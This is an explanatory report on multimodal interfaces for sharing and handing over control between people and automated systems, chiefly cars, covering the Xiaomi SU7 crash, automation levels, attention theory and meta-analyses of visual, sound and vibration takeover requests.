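# Multimodal interfaces for sharing control between people and autonomous systems

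## What does it mean to share control with an autonomous system?

Sharing control with an autonomous system means that a person and the machine's own computation each partly determine what a car, aircraft, robot or computer program does next. The person, or operator, may drive, supervise or only give occasional directions. In each case the two need an interface, which may use lamps and screens, sounds, vibration, forces on a steering wheel or stick, gestures or speech. An interface is multimodal when it uses two or more of these channels to inform the operator or receive commands. Engineers first studied shared control in the 1960s and 1970s with remotely controlled robots and submersibles, and much of the evidence now comes from cars.

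### A car nears roadworks

On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui, in eastern China. Its Navigate on Autopilot function, which manages speed, lane changes and ramps, was driving. Roadworks had closed part of the road, and traffic had to cross into the opposite lane, Shen reported in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*. According to Xiaomi's timeline, relayed by Carscoops, the car warned "Obstacle ahead" at 10:44:24 p.m. and began to brake. One second later the driver took over, steered 22 degrees to the left and applied 31% brake pressure. After another second the driver steered slightly to the right and braked a little harder. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the impact three seconds after the driver took over. The car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, and all three people on board died.

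In those few seconds the driver had to find out that the lane ended, that the automation was handing over control, and where the open lane ran. The driver then had to choose between braking hard and swerving, and carry out the movements, perhaps with hands that had been off the wheel. Lew (2025) reported in *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash* that the car had issued alerts earlier in the drive because the driver was apparently not holding the wheel. The words "Obstacle ahead" leave out most of what the driver needed, including how far away the obstacle is, which path is free, and whether the car will deal with the obstacle by itself.

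In research on handovers, a takeover request is a signal for the person to resume control from the automation. Takeover time runs from that request, or from the critical event, to the person's first intervention. The time budget runs from the request until the automation reaches its limit. In this case the takeover time was short, about one second, and the time budget was at most four seconds, or somewhat over 100 metres of road. A short takeover time alone is therefore poor evidence that a handover worked.

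### Trading, sharing and supervising

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT report on underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, draws the distinction on which the field rests, between sharing control and trading it. A person and a machine share control when they do the same task at the same time. They trade control when they do it at different times and hand it over. The SU7 and its driver traded control, since the software steered first and then the driver did.

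Both build on the older idea of supervisory control, which Ferrell and Sheridan described in 1967 while studying control of a remote robot. The operator sets intermediate goals, and the robot reaches some of them independently. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) notes that Ferrell and Sheridan already counted communication between operator and machine among the main difficulties. *Telerobotics* (2016), a chapter on remotely controlled robots, describes a spectrum with direct manual control at one end, supervisory control at the other, and many kinds of shared control between them.

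Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a ten-step scale of automation, restated in a presentation at GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems. At step 1 the person does everything. At step 2 the computer offers options, at step 3 it suggests one, and at step 4 it selects an action that the person may accept or refuse. The scale orders systems by who chooses. The distinction between trading and sharing control adds when each party acts, which the scale leaves out.

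A single trip can mix shared and traded control. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes a driver whose steering wheel applies guiding forces while adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead. The driver shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed. If the accelerator pedal also pushes back against the foot, the driver shares control of both.

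The guiding wheel is an example of haptic shared control, in which the person and the machine both apply force to one control, and the position of that control steers the vehicle. The level of haptic authority is how strongly the machine's forces hold the control to the machine's target position. In other designs, the person and the machine don't share a physical control, and software blends their commands using a rule for how much weight each receives, which engineers call arbitration. Something like shared input has reached ordinary customers. The Mercedes system that King (2026) reviews in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* lets drivers nudge the car through awkward situations.

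Abbink and colleagues wanted a stricter definition of "shared control" because authors were using the term for almost any arrangement in which a person still had a role. Their definition requires person and machine to act together in one continuous loop of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes traded control, in which the two take turns. It also excludes the computers that stabilise some military aircraft, since no pilot could do that job by hand. Warnings and decision aids don't qualify because they help only with perceiving. A warning alerts the driver to an obstacle, but the driver must still decide and act alone.

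The term is still used more loosely than that. Hagenow's (2026) survey of the robotics literature stays close to the strict definition, in which a human gives input to an intelligent robot and the system combines the actions of both. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) also counts it as shared control when a car proposes a route that the driver can overrule before setting off. Abbink and colleagues would probably call this decision support. The narrow definition is useful for comparing steering systems but too narrow for asking who stays in charge, because warnings and advice also govern joint decisions. In the SU7, a two-word warning largely determined when the driver acted and on what information, so this report covers warnings, advice and conversation as well as forces on a steering wheel.

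### Levels 2 and 3

For cars, the usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's engineering standard *J3016* (2021), *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. It defines levels of automation from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, automation on any road a person could drive. Most handover problems occur at Levels 2 and 3.

At Level 2, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver constantly watches the road, responds to events there and supervises the system. The driver must be ready to take over all the driving immediately. At Level 3, the system also watches the road and responds to events, within the conditions it was designed for. The driver may do other things but must respond to a takeover request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after making one. The standard gives the example of a traffic-jam system that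 reaches a crash scene and has to hand over control so that the driver can steer around it. De Winter and colleagues report that lead times of 10 to 30 seconds are under discussion for such systems.

Lew says the kind of assistance in the SU7 still requires drivers to hold the wheel and stay alert, which corresponds to Level 2. The standard does not guarantee Level 2 drivers any warning time.

Manufacturers are not moving beyond this awkward arrangement for now. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reported in November 2026 that Mercedes and BMW are leaving Level 3 for the time being while their driver-assistance systems take on more tasks. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) describes a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h, though they must keep watching and always be ready to take over.

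### Six pitfalls of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) write in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A driver who no longer steers, for example, has to monitor the automation instead. De Winter and colleagues list six problems with this monitoring role. Researchers have studied these problems mostly under traded control, and de Winter and colleagues disagree among themselves over whether haptic shared control would solve them.

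Loss of awareness comes first on their list. Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In their example, a driver has to see that a sports car's front wheel is turned, realise that the car might pull out, and expect to brake. Mode awareness means knowing which functions of the automation are active and what they will do. A driver who lets go of the wheel believing that lane-keeping is on, when it has switched itself off, makes a mode error, which is an action that would suit a different mode from the actual one. But in some studies automation improved drivers' situation awareness, provided they had a reason to stay attentive, probably because not having to steer left them with attention to spare.

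The evidence for deskilling, the loss of manual skill through lack of practice, is thinner. In a 1958 experiment by Ammons and colleagues, people learned to keep a model plane level and on target, then did not practise for one or two years. They performed worse when they returned and needed about 15 minutes to recover, but this was a laboratory task with no automation. Airline pilots on short routes fly better by hand than those on long routes, who land less often, but the two groups compared flew different aircraft. If the effect is real, a driver who has to take over at a lane closure would not have 15 minutes to recover.

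Workload is how much of a person's mental and physical capacity a task uses, and researchers estimate it with questionnaires, secondary tasks and bodily signals such as heart rate. Automation tends to make workload uneven. A control-room operator may have almost nothing to do for hours, until one minor fault sets off dozens of alarms. Each alarm may call for a response while the operator is still trying to work out what has happened.

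People also adapt their behaviour to a new safeguard in ways that reduce its benefit. When shipowners fitted radar in the mid-twentieth century, ships began to travel faster through the seaways. Drivers in a simulator likewise chose higher speeds with adaptive cruise control than without it.

Misuse is unjustified reliance on automation. Viviani (2026), in *Dashcam*, reports that a Tesla hit a California Highway Patrol cruiser and injured two people. The driver claimed to have been asleep while the car drove itself. Most misuse is less blatant. Radlmayr and colleagues found in 2018 that drivers braked later in a takeover situation when the automation had been perfectly reliable than when it had worked half the time, presumably because they expected it to handle the situation. This is close to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice or action even when available evidence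 shows it is wrong. Satellite navigation provides everyday examples. Lin and colleagues reviewed 158 incidents in which drivers either followed a device's bad directions or failed to act because the device gave no prompt, and 28% involved a death.

The last pitfall is disuse, the reverse problem, in which people leave a system off when it would have helped. Drivers who switch off lane-keeping assistance say it annoys or distracts them. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers cannot simply remove them, because a warning that comes early enough to be useful will sometimes prove unnecessary. Raising the warning threshold makes false alarms rarer, but true ones may then come too late to help.

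### What each channel can carry

Visual displays convey the most spatial detail. A screen can show the planned path, the closed lane and the name of the active mode, and keep them visible for the operator to check again. But the operator has to be looking, and clutter can hide the information. Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, and a short tone takes a fraction of a second, although noise may mask it and repetition makes it irritating. A vibrotactile signal, which is a vibration on the skin from a seat, wheel or vest, is about as quick. It can also indicate left or right without disturbing anyone else, but Li and colleagues note that touch is usually less expressive than the other senses. Lamps, tones and vibrations only carry information from machine to person, so the person needs another way to respond, such as a pedal, a button or a gesture in front of a camera.

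Force is different because it carries information in both directions at once. A driver who holds a wheel that pulls to the left feels what the machine is about to do, and the machine measures how hard the driver resists. Abbink and colleagues make it a design rule for shared control that each party should directly perceive how the other is altering its intended action, without waiting for the vehicle to move. Force is as fast as touch, but it can convey little beyond direction and firmness, and it can't convey the reason for an action.

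Conversation runs in both directions, though the operator and the system have to take turns. An operator can ask why the system is slowing down or tell it to take the next exit. But speech is slow. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a ten-word sentence lasts four seconds, as long as the SU7 took to reach the barrier after its warning.

A message's content therefore has to fit the time available. Li and colleagues match three levels of information to the three parts of situation awareness: the machine's present state, its reasons, and what it will do next. They recommend giving state information at the moment of action and saving plans for quieter periods. "Obstacle ahead" describes the present state, and with four seconds left there was hardly time for more. A notice about the closed lane, given a kilometre earlier, could have included all three. Designers can also combine channels, which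 may make a message harder to miss or may overload the person receiving it.

### Being in charge

An operator is in charge when they know what the system is doing, can change it in time, and do so when it is wrong.

Formal authority is weaker. The SAE standard defines a person's role by what the system's design expects of them, whatever they actually do. A driver who neglects the road while cruise control is on "still has the role of driver", according to SAE International. By the same reasoning, the sleeping Tesla driver still had that role, and with it full formal authority. So did a drunk driver who, according to Construction Equipment's *Drunk Driver Puts Tesla in Self-Driving Mode, Hits Arrow Boards* (2026), left the driving to the car on an Indiana interstate until it hit roadworks equipment.

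The conditions can also fail one at a time. A driver who is mistaken about which mode is active may be alert, quick and willing to intervene, but still do the wrong thing because the first condition isn't met. Someone who follows a navigation device past a sign that contradicts it has the knowledge and the time but does not act. The SU7 driver did act, within about a second, but lacked time, or perhaps the awareness that would have made the time sufficient. A driver already watching the lane closure might have braked sooner and harder. Abbink and colleagues ask designers of shared control to ensure that, in a conflict, the person has "the time and ability" to influence the machine, neither of which a right to override provides.

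Sharing control affects who takes the blame for a crash. In a 2022 study by Beckers and colleagues, which de Winter and colleagues cite, people judged a crash that an attentive driver could in principle have prevented after the automation suddenly failed. They blamed the driver rather than the manufacturer or the legislator.

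## When does a signal to a second sense help, and when does it get in the way?

In a car that already has a warning tone, a vibrating seat can repeat the tone's message, so that a driver who misses one signal still catches the other. It can also carry different information, such as which side another car is approaching from, when the driver's eyes and ears are already busy. Wenzel and Godfroy-Cooper, in *Advanced Multimodal Solutions for Information Presentation*, a summary of work for NASA, list further uses, such as standing in for a sense that is temporarily unavailable. Of these uses, only repeating a message and relieving busy senses have detailed theories behind them.

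### Relieving a busy sense

The theory behind relief concerns how people divide attention between tasks. Multiple resource theory holds that people have several partly separate supplies of attention, and that two tasks disturb each other more when they share more of them. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, Wickens recounts how a comparison of more than 50 studies led to this theory. Earlier, in a 1973 book, the psychologist Kahneman had described attention as a single pool of mental effort on which every task draws. With a single pool, how badly two tasks disturb each other would depend only on their difficulty. But some pairs of tasks go together much better than others, and in some pairs one task can become harder without any loss on the other.

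The theory distinguishes mental resources in four ways. Perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action. Spatial information uses different resources from words, and hearing uses different ones from sight. Within sight, focal vision, used to read text and recognise objects, is separate from ambient vision, which covers the whole visual field and is used to sense movement and orientation. A driver can glance down at a screen and still keep the car in its lane by using ambient vision.

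In its simplest form, the theory gives a score for how much two tasks interfere. Each task counts 0 if it runs automatically, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair gets another point for each of the four distinctions on which both tasks need the same resource, so the total runs from 0 to 8. Suppose a driver is watching for hazards when a text message appears on the dashboard. If both tasks are easy, they count 2 points. Both also involve perceiving, use the eyes and need focal vision, which adds 3. Hazards are spatial and text is verbal, so there is no fourth point and the total is 5. If the driver hears the message instead, the tasks share only the perceiving stage and the total drops to 3. If the voice describes a route that the driver has to picture, the message becomes spatial and the total is 4. *Effects of verbal tasks on driving simulator performance* also derives from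 the theory that spoken spatial information should interfere with driving more than spoken words. Typing a reply on a phone adds a conflict in action, because typing and steering both need guided hand movements. Dictating the reply should interfere less.

Horrey and Wickens tested a version of this score in a driving simulator, with roads of three levels of difficulty and a second task presented by sound, on a head-up display or on a lower screen. Across the nine conditions, the model accounted for 98% of the variation in how much the second task impaired responses to unexpected hazards. That is impressive for so crude a score, but it describes differences among nine averages. The model predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because this version left out ambient vision and partly because drivers protected their lane keeping at the expense of everything else. Wickens intends the model for ranking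 interfaces, not for predicting whether a driver will perform well enough. It is also of little use when the operator has attention to spare, because it deals with what happens when tasks together demand too much.

The four distinctions do not include touch, which Wickens listed in 2008 as an open problem. Castle (2007), in *The Workload Implications of Haptic Displays in Multi-Display Environments*, took the theory to imply that touch signals would not interfere with visual or auditory ones. Scerra and Brill later had people do a counting task by touch alongside a second task by sight, hearing or touch, and *Multi-modal Interruptions on Primary Task* cites their results as evidence that touch belongs in the theory. If it does, a vibration should suit an operator who is reading or listening, but be less suitable for one whose hands are already feeling for something, such as the push of a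 guiding steering wheel.

*Multimodal Information Presentation in Support of Timesharing and Effective Interruption Management* (Ho, Nikolic and Sarter, 2001) compared signals to sight, hearing and touch. Thirty-two students managed simulated air traffic on a screen, with about 16 aircraft at the busiest times. Occasionally they also had to count fast pulses among slow ones. The pulses were flashing circles, beeps or vibrations on the wrists. The students did about 37% of the beep and vibration counts while continuing to manage the air traffic, but only 16% of the flash counts. When a count could wait, they put off the flashes for 22.4 seconds on average and the beeps for 14.7. Counting flashes while managing air traffic also led to the most errors, although the students counted equally well with all three senses when they did the counts separately.

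These results fit multiple resource theory, but eye movements could also explain them, because people cannot look at two places at once and the circles flashed at the bottom of the screen. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and argue that spreading tasks across the senses is worthwhile either way. That seems right for this screen, but the dispute matters for head-up displays, which put a message close to where the driver is already looking. If eye movements are the only problem, such a display solves it. If visual attention is also limited, the message still competes with the road for attention.

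*Supporting Interruption Management and Multimodal Interface Design* (Lu, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) pooled experiments on interruptions of this kind. According to *Effect of Redundant Haptic Information on Task Performance during Visuo-Tactile Task Interruption*, they found that people with a visual main task did better when the interruption came by touch than when it came by sight. In two pooled analyses covering 29 studies of simulated vehicle control, people handled an interruption better when it came by sound, but their control of the vehicle generally did not improve. One likely reason is what Wickens calls auditory preemption, in which a sound draws attention even when the operator's main task is more important.

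### Two signals in a race

People usually respond faster to two signals that carry the same message than to either one alone. This can happen even if the brain doesn't combine the signals. The time each signal takes to register varies, so a person who responds to whichever registers first will be faster on average. Similarly, the average winning time in a series of two-person races is better than either runner's own average. Psychologists call this account the race model.

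Suppose that by a given moment 30% of people have responded to a sound presented alone, and 40% to a vibration presented alone. If the two signals race independently, 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of people have responded to neither, so 58% have responded to the pair. But the signals may not be independent. People who are slow to notice the sound might be the quick ones with the vibration. In the extreme case the two groups don't overlap at all, and 30 + 40 = 70% have responded. No race can produce more than that. In general, with *T* for the response time and *t* for the chosen moment, the limit is

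$$P(T_{both} \le t) \;\le\; P(T_{sound} \le t) + P(T_{vibration} \le t)$$

This is Miller's bound. Only a figure above 70% shows that the brain combines the two signals before the person responds. A figure of 65% is compatible with a race but doesn't rule out combination. The test can detect combination only among the faster responses, because the two shares later sum to more than 100%. It also assumes that each signal is as fast in the pair as it is alone.

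Gaillet, Suied and colleagues (2025), in *Auditory–tactile presentation accelerates target detection in a multitasking situation*, applied the test to people busy with other tasks. Participants wore headphones and a vibrating belt, and pulled a joystick trigger whenever they noticed a signal. They did only this in one session, but in the other they also carried out four simulated piloting tasks: keeping a cursor centred, watching gauges, answering radio calls and keeping two tanks at the right level. The table gives average response times for the 21 people in the analysis.

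| Signal | Detection only | With piloting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 260 ms | 599 ms |
| Vibration | 323 ms | 626 ms |
| Both, on the same side | 256 ms | 548 ms |

During the piloting tasks, people responded faster to the pair than to either signal alone. The gain never exceeded Miller's bound, so a simple race, in which people respond to whichever signal they detect first, is enough to explain it. Without the piloting tasks, people responded no faster to the pair than to the sound alone. A race explains this too, because a signal that is rarely detected first does little to shorten response times. The two signals were more evenly matched during the piloting tasks, so having both helped.

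People responded 51 milliseconds faster to the paired signals than to sound alone. At 116 km/h, the speed of the Xiaomi SU7 in the Anhui crash, that is about 1.6 metres of road. The piloting tasks slowed responses by about 300 milliseconds, six times as much. People also missed no fewer signals with the pair than with sound alone, although the main reason for repeating a message is to get it noticed.

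A signal to a second sense helps more when people would otherwise have to search for the information. In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi sensory cues* (2013), 60 people looked for targets on several screens. Combined sound and touch cues improved search speed by more than 43% and cut missed targets by 86%, compared with no cues. In *Multimodal feedback enhances human belief updating performance and reduces cognitive load*, a 2026 experiment with drones, people took 3.23 seconds to notice a change in the wind with numbers on a panel, 2.61 seconds with graphics added, and 1.67 seconds with both graphics and vibration added. But three changing numbers are a poor way to show wind, so a good part of this gain probably reflects how hard the panel was to use.

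Repeating a sound signal visually can also make the message last. *Auditory Visual Interactions*, a US Army handbook chapter, recommends pairing sound with a visual message that stays on the display until the person dismisses it. In the pooled vehicle studies, people who both saw and heard a verbal message responded more accurately but more slowly, perhaps because they checked one version against the other.

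### What the pooled studies found

A meta-analysis puts results from different tasks on one scale. The usual scale here is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

*Comparing the effects of visual-auditory and visual-tactile feedback on user performance* (Burke, Prewett and colleagues, 2006) pooled 43 studies and found that adding a second sense to visual feedback improved performance overall, though how much depended on the workload and the number of tasks. List Apart's *Multimodal perception when multitasking works* similarly advises web designers to add touch for people who are busy or doing several things, and sound for people with one task and a normal workload. The table lists results from a separate meta-analysis of sight and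 touch alongside those from a later meta-analysis of 58 studies and 1,104 people on force feedback in remote control and virtual reality.

| Comparison | Measure or condition | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Sight and touch, against sight alone | Overall | 0.38 |
| | Reaction time | 0.63 |
| | High workload | 0.84 |
| | Several tasks at once | 0.77 |
| Force feedback, against none | Task success | 0.75 |
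| | Completion time | 0.22 |
| Vibration in place of force, against none | Task success | 0.21 |

The last row shows why touch should not be treated as one channel. The benefit is 0.75 when operators feel a remote gripper push back, because they know at once how hard it is pressing, but only 0.21 when they feel a buzz and have to translate it into a force. Force feedback lowered peak forces in surgical tasks (*g* = 1.06), where pressing too hard can damage tissue, but raised them somewhat in other tasks (*g* = −0.40), where usually nothing breaks. The results also varied between studies by more than chance would explain, so none of these averages reliably predicts the effect of a particular device.

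In *A Meta-Analysis of Vibrotactile and Visual Information Displays for Improving Task Performance*, Prewett, Elliott and colleagues (2012) pooled 45 studies and distinguished between adding vibration to a visual signal and replacing the visual signal with vibration. Adding vibration improved task performance. As a replacement, vibration worked well for alerts but poorly for direction cues. An alert only has to convey that something needs attention, but a direction cue has to convey a bearing, which an arrow on a screen can show exactly.

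Vibration can still guide people when a rough heading is enough. *The Role of Tactile Cueing in Multimodal Displays*, a NASA memorandum (Wenzel and Godfroy-Cooper, 2021), describes a belt with eight vibrating elements that van Erp and colleagues tested on walkers, a helicopter pilot and a boat pilot. The element that vibrated showed the direction of the next waypoint, and everyone reached every waypoint. The rhythm of the vibration also indicated distance, but this did not help the walkers finish sooner.

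### What a second signal costs

When signals to different senses compete, people tend to favor the visual one. In experiments on the Colavita effect, people who must press one key for a light and another for a tone often press only the light's key when both come at once, and some don't notice the tone at all. A tone that accompanies a bright display may therefore contribute less than its designer expects.

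Busy people also miss signals that they would otherwise catch. Gaillet and colleagues' participants missed 0.10% of signals when detection was their only task and 11.35% during the piloting tasks, which were mostly visual. Conversation can interfere even more with sounds. In a driving simulator study by Mohebbi, Gray and Tan, which the NASA memorandum reviews, a collision warning by sound was highly effective during driving alone and totally ineffective during a simple phone conversation. A vibration warning still worked during the simple conversation and lost much of its effect only during a complex one. Multiple resource theory would predict the failure of the sound warning, since the conversation and the warning both need hearing. The weaker effect of vibration during complex conversation suggests that there is also a general limit on attention, which no choice of channel avoids.

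People also respond more slowly when a signal comes through a sense they were not expecting. Gaillet and colleagues kept this delay out of their results by presenting each kind of signal in its own block of trials, so participants always knew whether to expect a sound, a vibration or both. Drivers get no such notice before a rare warning, so real delays are probably longer than those in the table. This may be a reason to pair signals, because a pair is more likely than a single signal to reach a sense the driver is already attending to.

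One signal can also mask another. In experiments by Gallace, Tan and Spence and by Ferris and colleagues, people failed to notice that a pattern of vibrations had moved or changed in strength, a tactile form of change blindness. People may therefore miss a warning from a seat that signals danger by making an existing vibration stronger. Background shaking is less of a problem, since people in a centrifuge could still read vibrations on the torso at six times normal gravity. Apparent masking may also be ordinary distraction. Radio calls slowed the responses of Gaillet and colleagues' participants from 558 to 581 milliseconds, but the delay was about the same for vibrations as for sounds, so the calls can't simply have drowned out the sounds.

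Two signals may interfere with each other if they seem to come from different places. Lee and colleagues tested warnings for drivers using adaptive cruise control and found that drivers braked no faster with an icon, a tone and vibration together than with any one of them. Ho, Reed and Spence found a clear gain when they paired a car horn from the dashboard with a vibration on the driver's stomach. Spence and Ho attribute the difference to location, because Lee and colleagues had put the icon and tone at eye level and the vibration at the seat and brake pedal. That explanation now looks weaker, because Gaillet and colleagues found almost the same average response time when sound and vibration were on opposite sides of the body (550 milliseconds) as when they were on the same side (548 milliseconds). Differences between the warnings could explain the conflict just as well.

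Conflicting content is a clearer problem. *Effects of audiovisual interactions on working memory* found that inconsistent sights and sounds interfered with each other, and that under high mental load people did worse with both senses than with one. Detailed signals can fail under high load even when they are consistent. Ferris and Sarter gave anaesthetists in a simulated operation a vest that continuously reported the patient's condition through vibrations. At low workload the vest worked better than alarms, presumably because the anaesthetists could anticipate problems. At high workload they tended to ignore the continuous signals and did better with separate warnings.

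Startle and annoyance are mostly problems with sound, since a person can look away from a lamp but can't stop hearing an alarm. A loud, abrupt tone can set off a reflex that tenses the neck and arms, which makes a careful steering correction harder. Annoyance builds more slowly and leads the operator to switch the system off. Adding a signal to a second sense need not increase annoyance. In the simulator experiments that *Advanced driver assistance systems* describes, drivers braked faster after a sound with a vibration than after either alone, and found the pair more urgent but no more frustrating. How irritating a signal is also depends on who receives it. Arroyo and Selker, in *Interruptions*, interrupted people with heat, smell, sound, vibration and light, and found that responses varied far more from person to person than among the five kinds of signal.

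### Comparing the senses fairly

In Gaillet and colleagues' figures for detection alone, hearing was faster than touch, at 260 milliseconds against 323. But they had kept the vibration weak so that nobody could hear it, and they point out that the sound was stronger relative to its detection threshold. The 63-millisecond gap may therefore come from the settings of the belt and headphones they used. Wenzel and Godfroy-Cooper consider this a general weakness of the research, because experimenters rarely check beforehand that their signals to different senses are equally easy to detect.

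Most claims that one sense is better than another are in doubt. In a simulated air traffic task by Ngo, Pierce and Spence, controllers did better when a tone accompanied the red highlight on two conflicting aircraft, but not when a vibration at the waist did. Mohebbi and colleagues found the opposite among drivers on the phone, who did better with vibration than with sound. *Multi-sensory feedback improves spatially compatible sensori-motor responses* found no reliable difference between response times to touch (462 milliseconds) and sight (489 milliseconds). The studies may disagree because their tasks differed or because some used stronger vibrations than others.

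An experimenter can match signals by finding the weakest sound and the weakest vibration that each participant can detect, then presenting both at a comparable strength above those levels. A match made in a quiet room may not hold in a noisy cab, so the experimenter would also have to check it under working conditions.

Comparing a pair of signals with each signal alone gives stronger evidence, as long as each signal has the same strength alone and in the pair. The experiment has to test every signal alone and in every combination, and many don't. *The effects of substitute multisensory feedback on task performance* reports one that did. People changing a virtual car wheel took 55.1 seconds with no added cues and 46.9 seconds with added visual cues, sounds and vibrations. The sounds and the vibrations each made a reliable difference, but the added visual cues did not. Even a complete design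 like this doesn't show whether strengthening one signal would have worked as well as using two, which matters because a louder tone is cheaper than a vibrating seat.

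## Which signals best bring a person back to take control?

Suppose a Level 3 car on a motorway detects a closed lane ahead while its driver is watching a series on a phone. The car sounds a tone, lights a red icon and shakes the seat. The driver has to notice at least one of these signals, look up and work out what is happening on the road, then put the phone down, get hands and feet to the controls, choose between braking and changing lanes, and do it. The takeover ends only when the car is back at a steady speed in a suitable lane. The choice of signal mostly affects the first few steps.

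### Timing a takeover

Researchers time the driver's response to different points in this sequence. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, list separate measures for when the gaze first moves, when the eyes reach the road, when the hands touch the wheel and when the driver intervenes. Reaction time usually ends at the first measurable response of any kind, while takeover time ends at the first real attempt to control the car. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, define that attempt as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. They don't count hands on the wheel as a takeover. Earlier experiments found that drivers put their hands on the wheel in about the same time whatever the situation, perhaps because the movement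 is largely reflex.

Takeover quality is how well the driver controls the car after taking over, commonly measured by how hard they brake or swerve and how close the car comes to hitting something. Quality can be poor even when takeover time is short, as in the Xiaomi crash, partly because people act before they understand the situation. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), a dissertation on vibration cues, cites findings that drivers need 7 to 12 seconds after a request to regain situation awareness, and up to 20 seconds to judge how fast the surrounding traffic is moving.

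### Does the choice of sense matter?

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Their analysis is still the field's baseline, although the studies date from 2018 or earlier. The mean takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds. Condition averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the slowest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study to find out what affects takeover time.

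| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, against a visual request alone | −1.41 s | 5 or fewer |
| Vibration, against a visual request alone | −1.41 s | 5 or fewer |
| Long time budget, against a short one | +1.35 s | 6 or more |
| Holding a device, against not holding one | +1.33 s | 6 or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert with no other task | +1.19 s | 5 or fewer |
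| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s | 6 or more |
| Any request, against none | −0.58 s | 6 or more |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | +0.29 s | 6 or more |

The top two figures in the table are the largest and among the least certain. With five studies, the significance test that Zhang and colleagues used cannot give a significant result even if all five point the same way. Across the 520 conditions, takeover time hardly correlated with whether the request used sound (0.12), vibration (−0.11) or vision (0.04). Conditions with a sound had a longer average takeover time than those without, 2.80 seconds against 2.33. This is probably because requests with sound were more common in studies of Level 3 and above, where people were often busy with something else. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for such differences, sound and vibration again went with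 shorter takeover times, while a visual signal made no reliable difference. It seems fairly safe to conclude that sound and vibration help, but not that they save 1.4 seconds.

A 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, summarised by Liang and colleagues, suggests a much smaller gain. It tested sight, sound and vibration alone and in every combination. Drivers talking on the phone took over after 2.56 seconds with a visual request alone, 2.49 with vibration alone and 2.32 with sound alone. Any two senses together took between 2.11 and 2.18 seconds, and all three took 2.22. The pattern was much the same for drivers watching a video. Sound was about a quarter of a second faster than sight, and adding a third sense didn't help. The pooled figure may be larger because visual signals slow drivers only slightly when they appear where the driver can see them, but much more when they don't. A few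 drivers who miss the icon altogether can raise the average by a second.

The newest pooled evidence is *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), an *Applied Ergonomics* meta-analysis of 19 studies. Drivers generally responded faster to touch signals than to visual ones, especially when they were busy with a visual task, and combining senses could improve on touch alone. The benefit of combining senses looks shaky, because Lan's 2025 thesis, *Investigating the effect of haptic feedback-based takeover request in supporting takeover performance*, put touch ahead of combined signals in what appears to be an earlier version of the same analysis. The published analysis also found that drivers often responded faster to touch signals on the hand than to signals from the seat. This is hard to apply in a Level 3 car, because a vibrating steering wheel can't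 alert someone whose hands are elsewhere, though a wristband or the driver's phone might.

*Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Cui, 2025) tested four combinations of visual, sound and vibration signals on 30 people who were watching a popular television series on a phone. The simulated car was travelling at 50 km/h and issued the takeover request 7 seconds before it would hit an obstacle. The visual signal was a red pop-up on the dashboard, the sound was a voice saying "Please take over the vehicle immediately", and the vibration came from a massage cushion. Reaction time ended when the driver had looked at the road and begun to move, and execution time ran from then until the driver had gripped the wheel and braked.

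| Request | Reaction time | Execution time | Failed takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight, sound and vibration | 0.99 s | 2.07 s | 1 of 29 |
| Sight and sound | 1.43 s | 2.12 s | 2 of 28 |
| Sound and vibration | 1.54 s | 2.01 s | 2 of 29 |
| Sight and vibration | 2.82 s | 3.51 s | 8 of 28 |

The request without sound worked poorly, with more than a quarter of takeovers failing. The average times to react and to carry out the takeover added up to 6.3 of the 7 seconds available. The other three requests differed little. People reacted soonest to the request that used all three senses, though not reliably sooner than to the one that used sight and sound, and they then took just as long to carry out the takeover.

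The voice was the only signal here that both gave instructions and reached people who were looking at the phone, so the results don't establish that a takeover request must include sound. The pop-up showed the same words where nobody was looking, and a buzz from a massage cushion doesn't obviously mean danger. Wang and colleagues also didn't test any single sense alone, so their experiment can't show how much a tone without words would have achieved.

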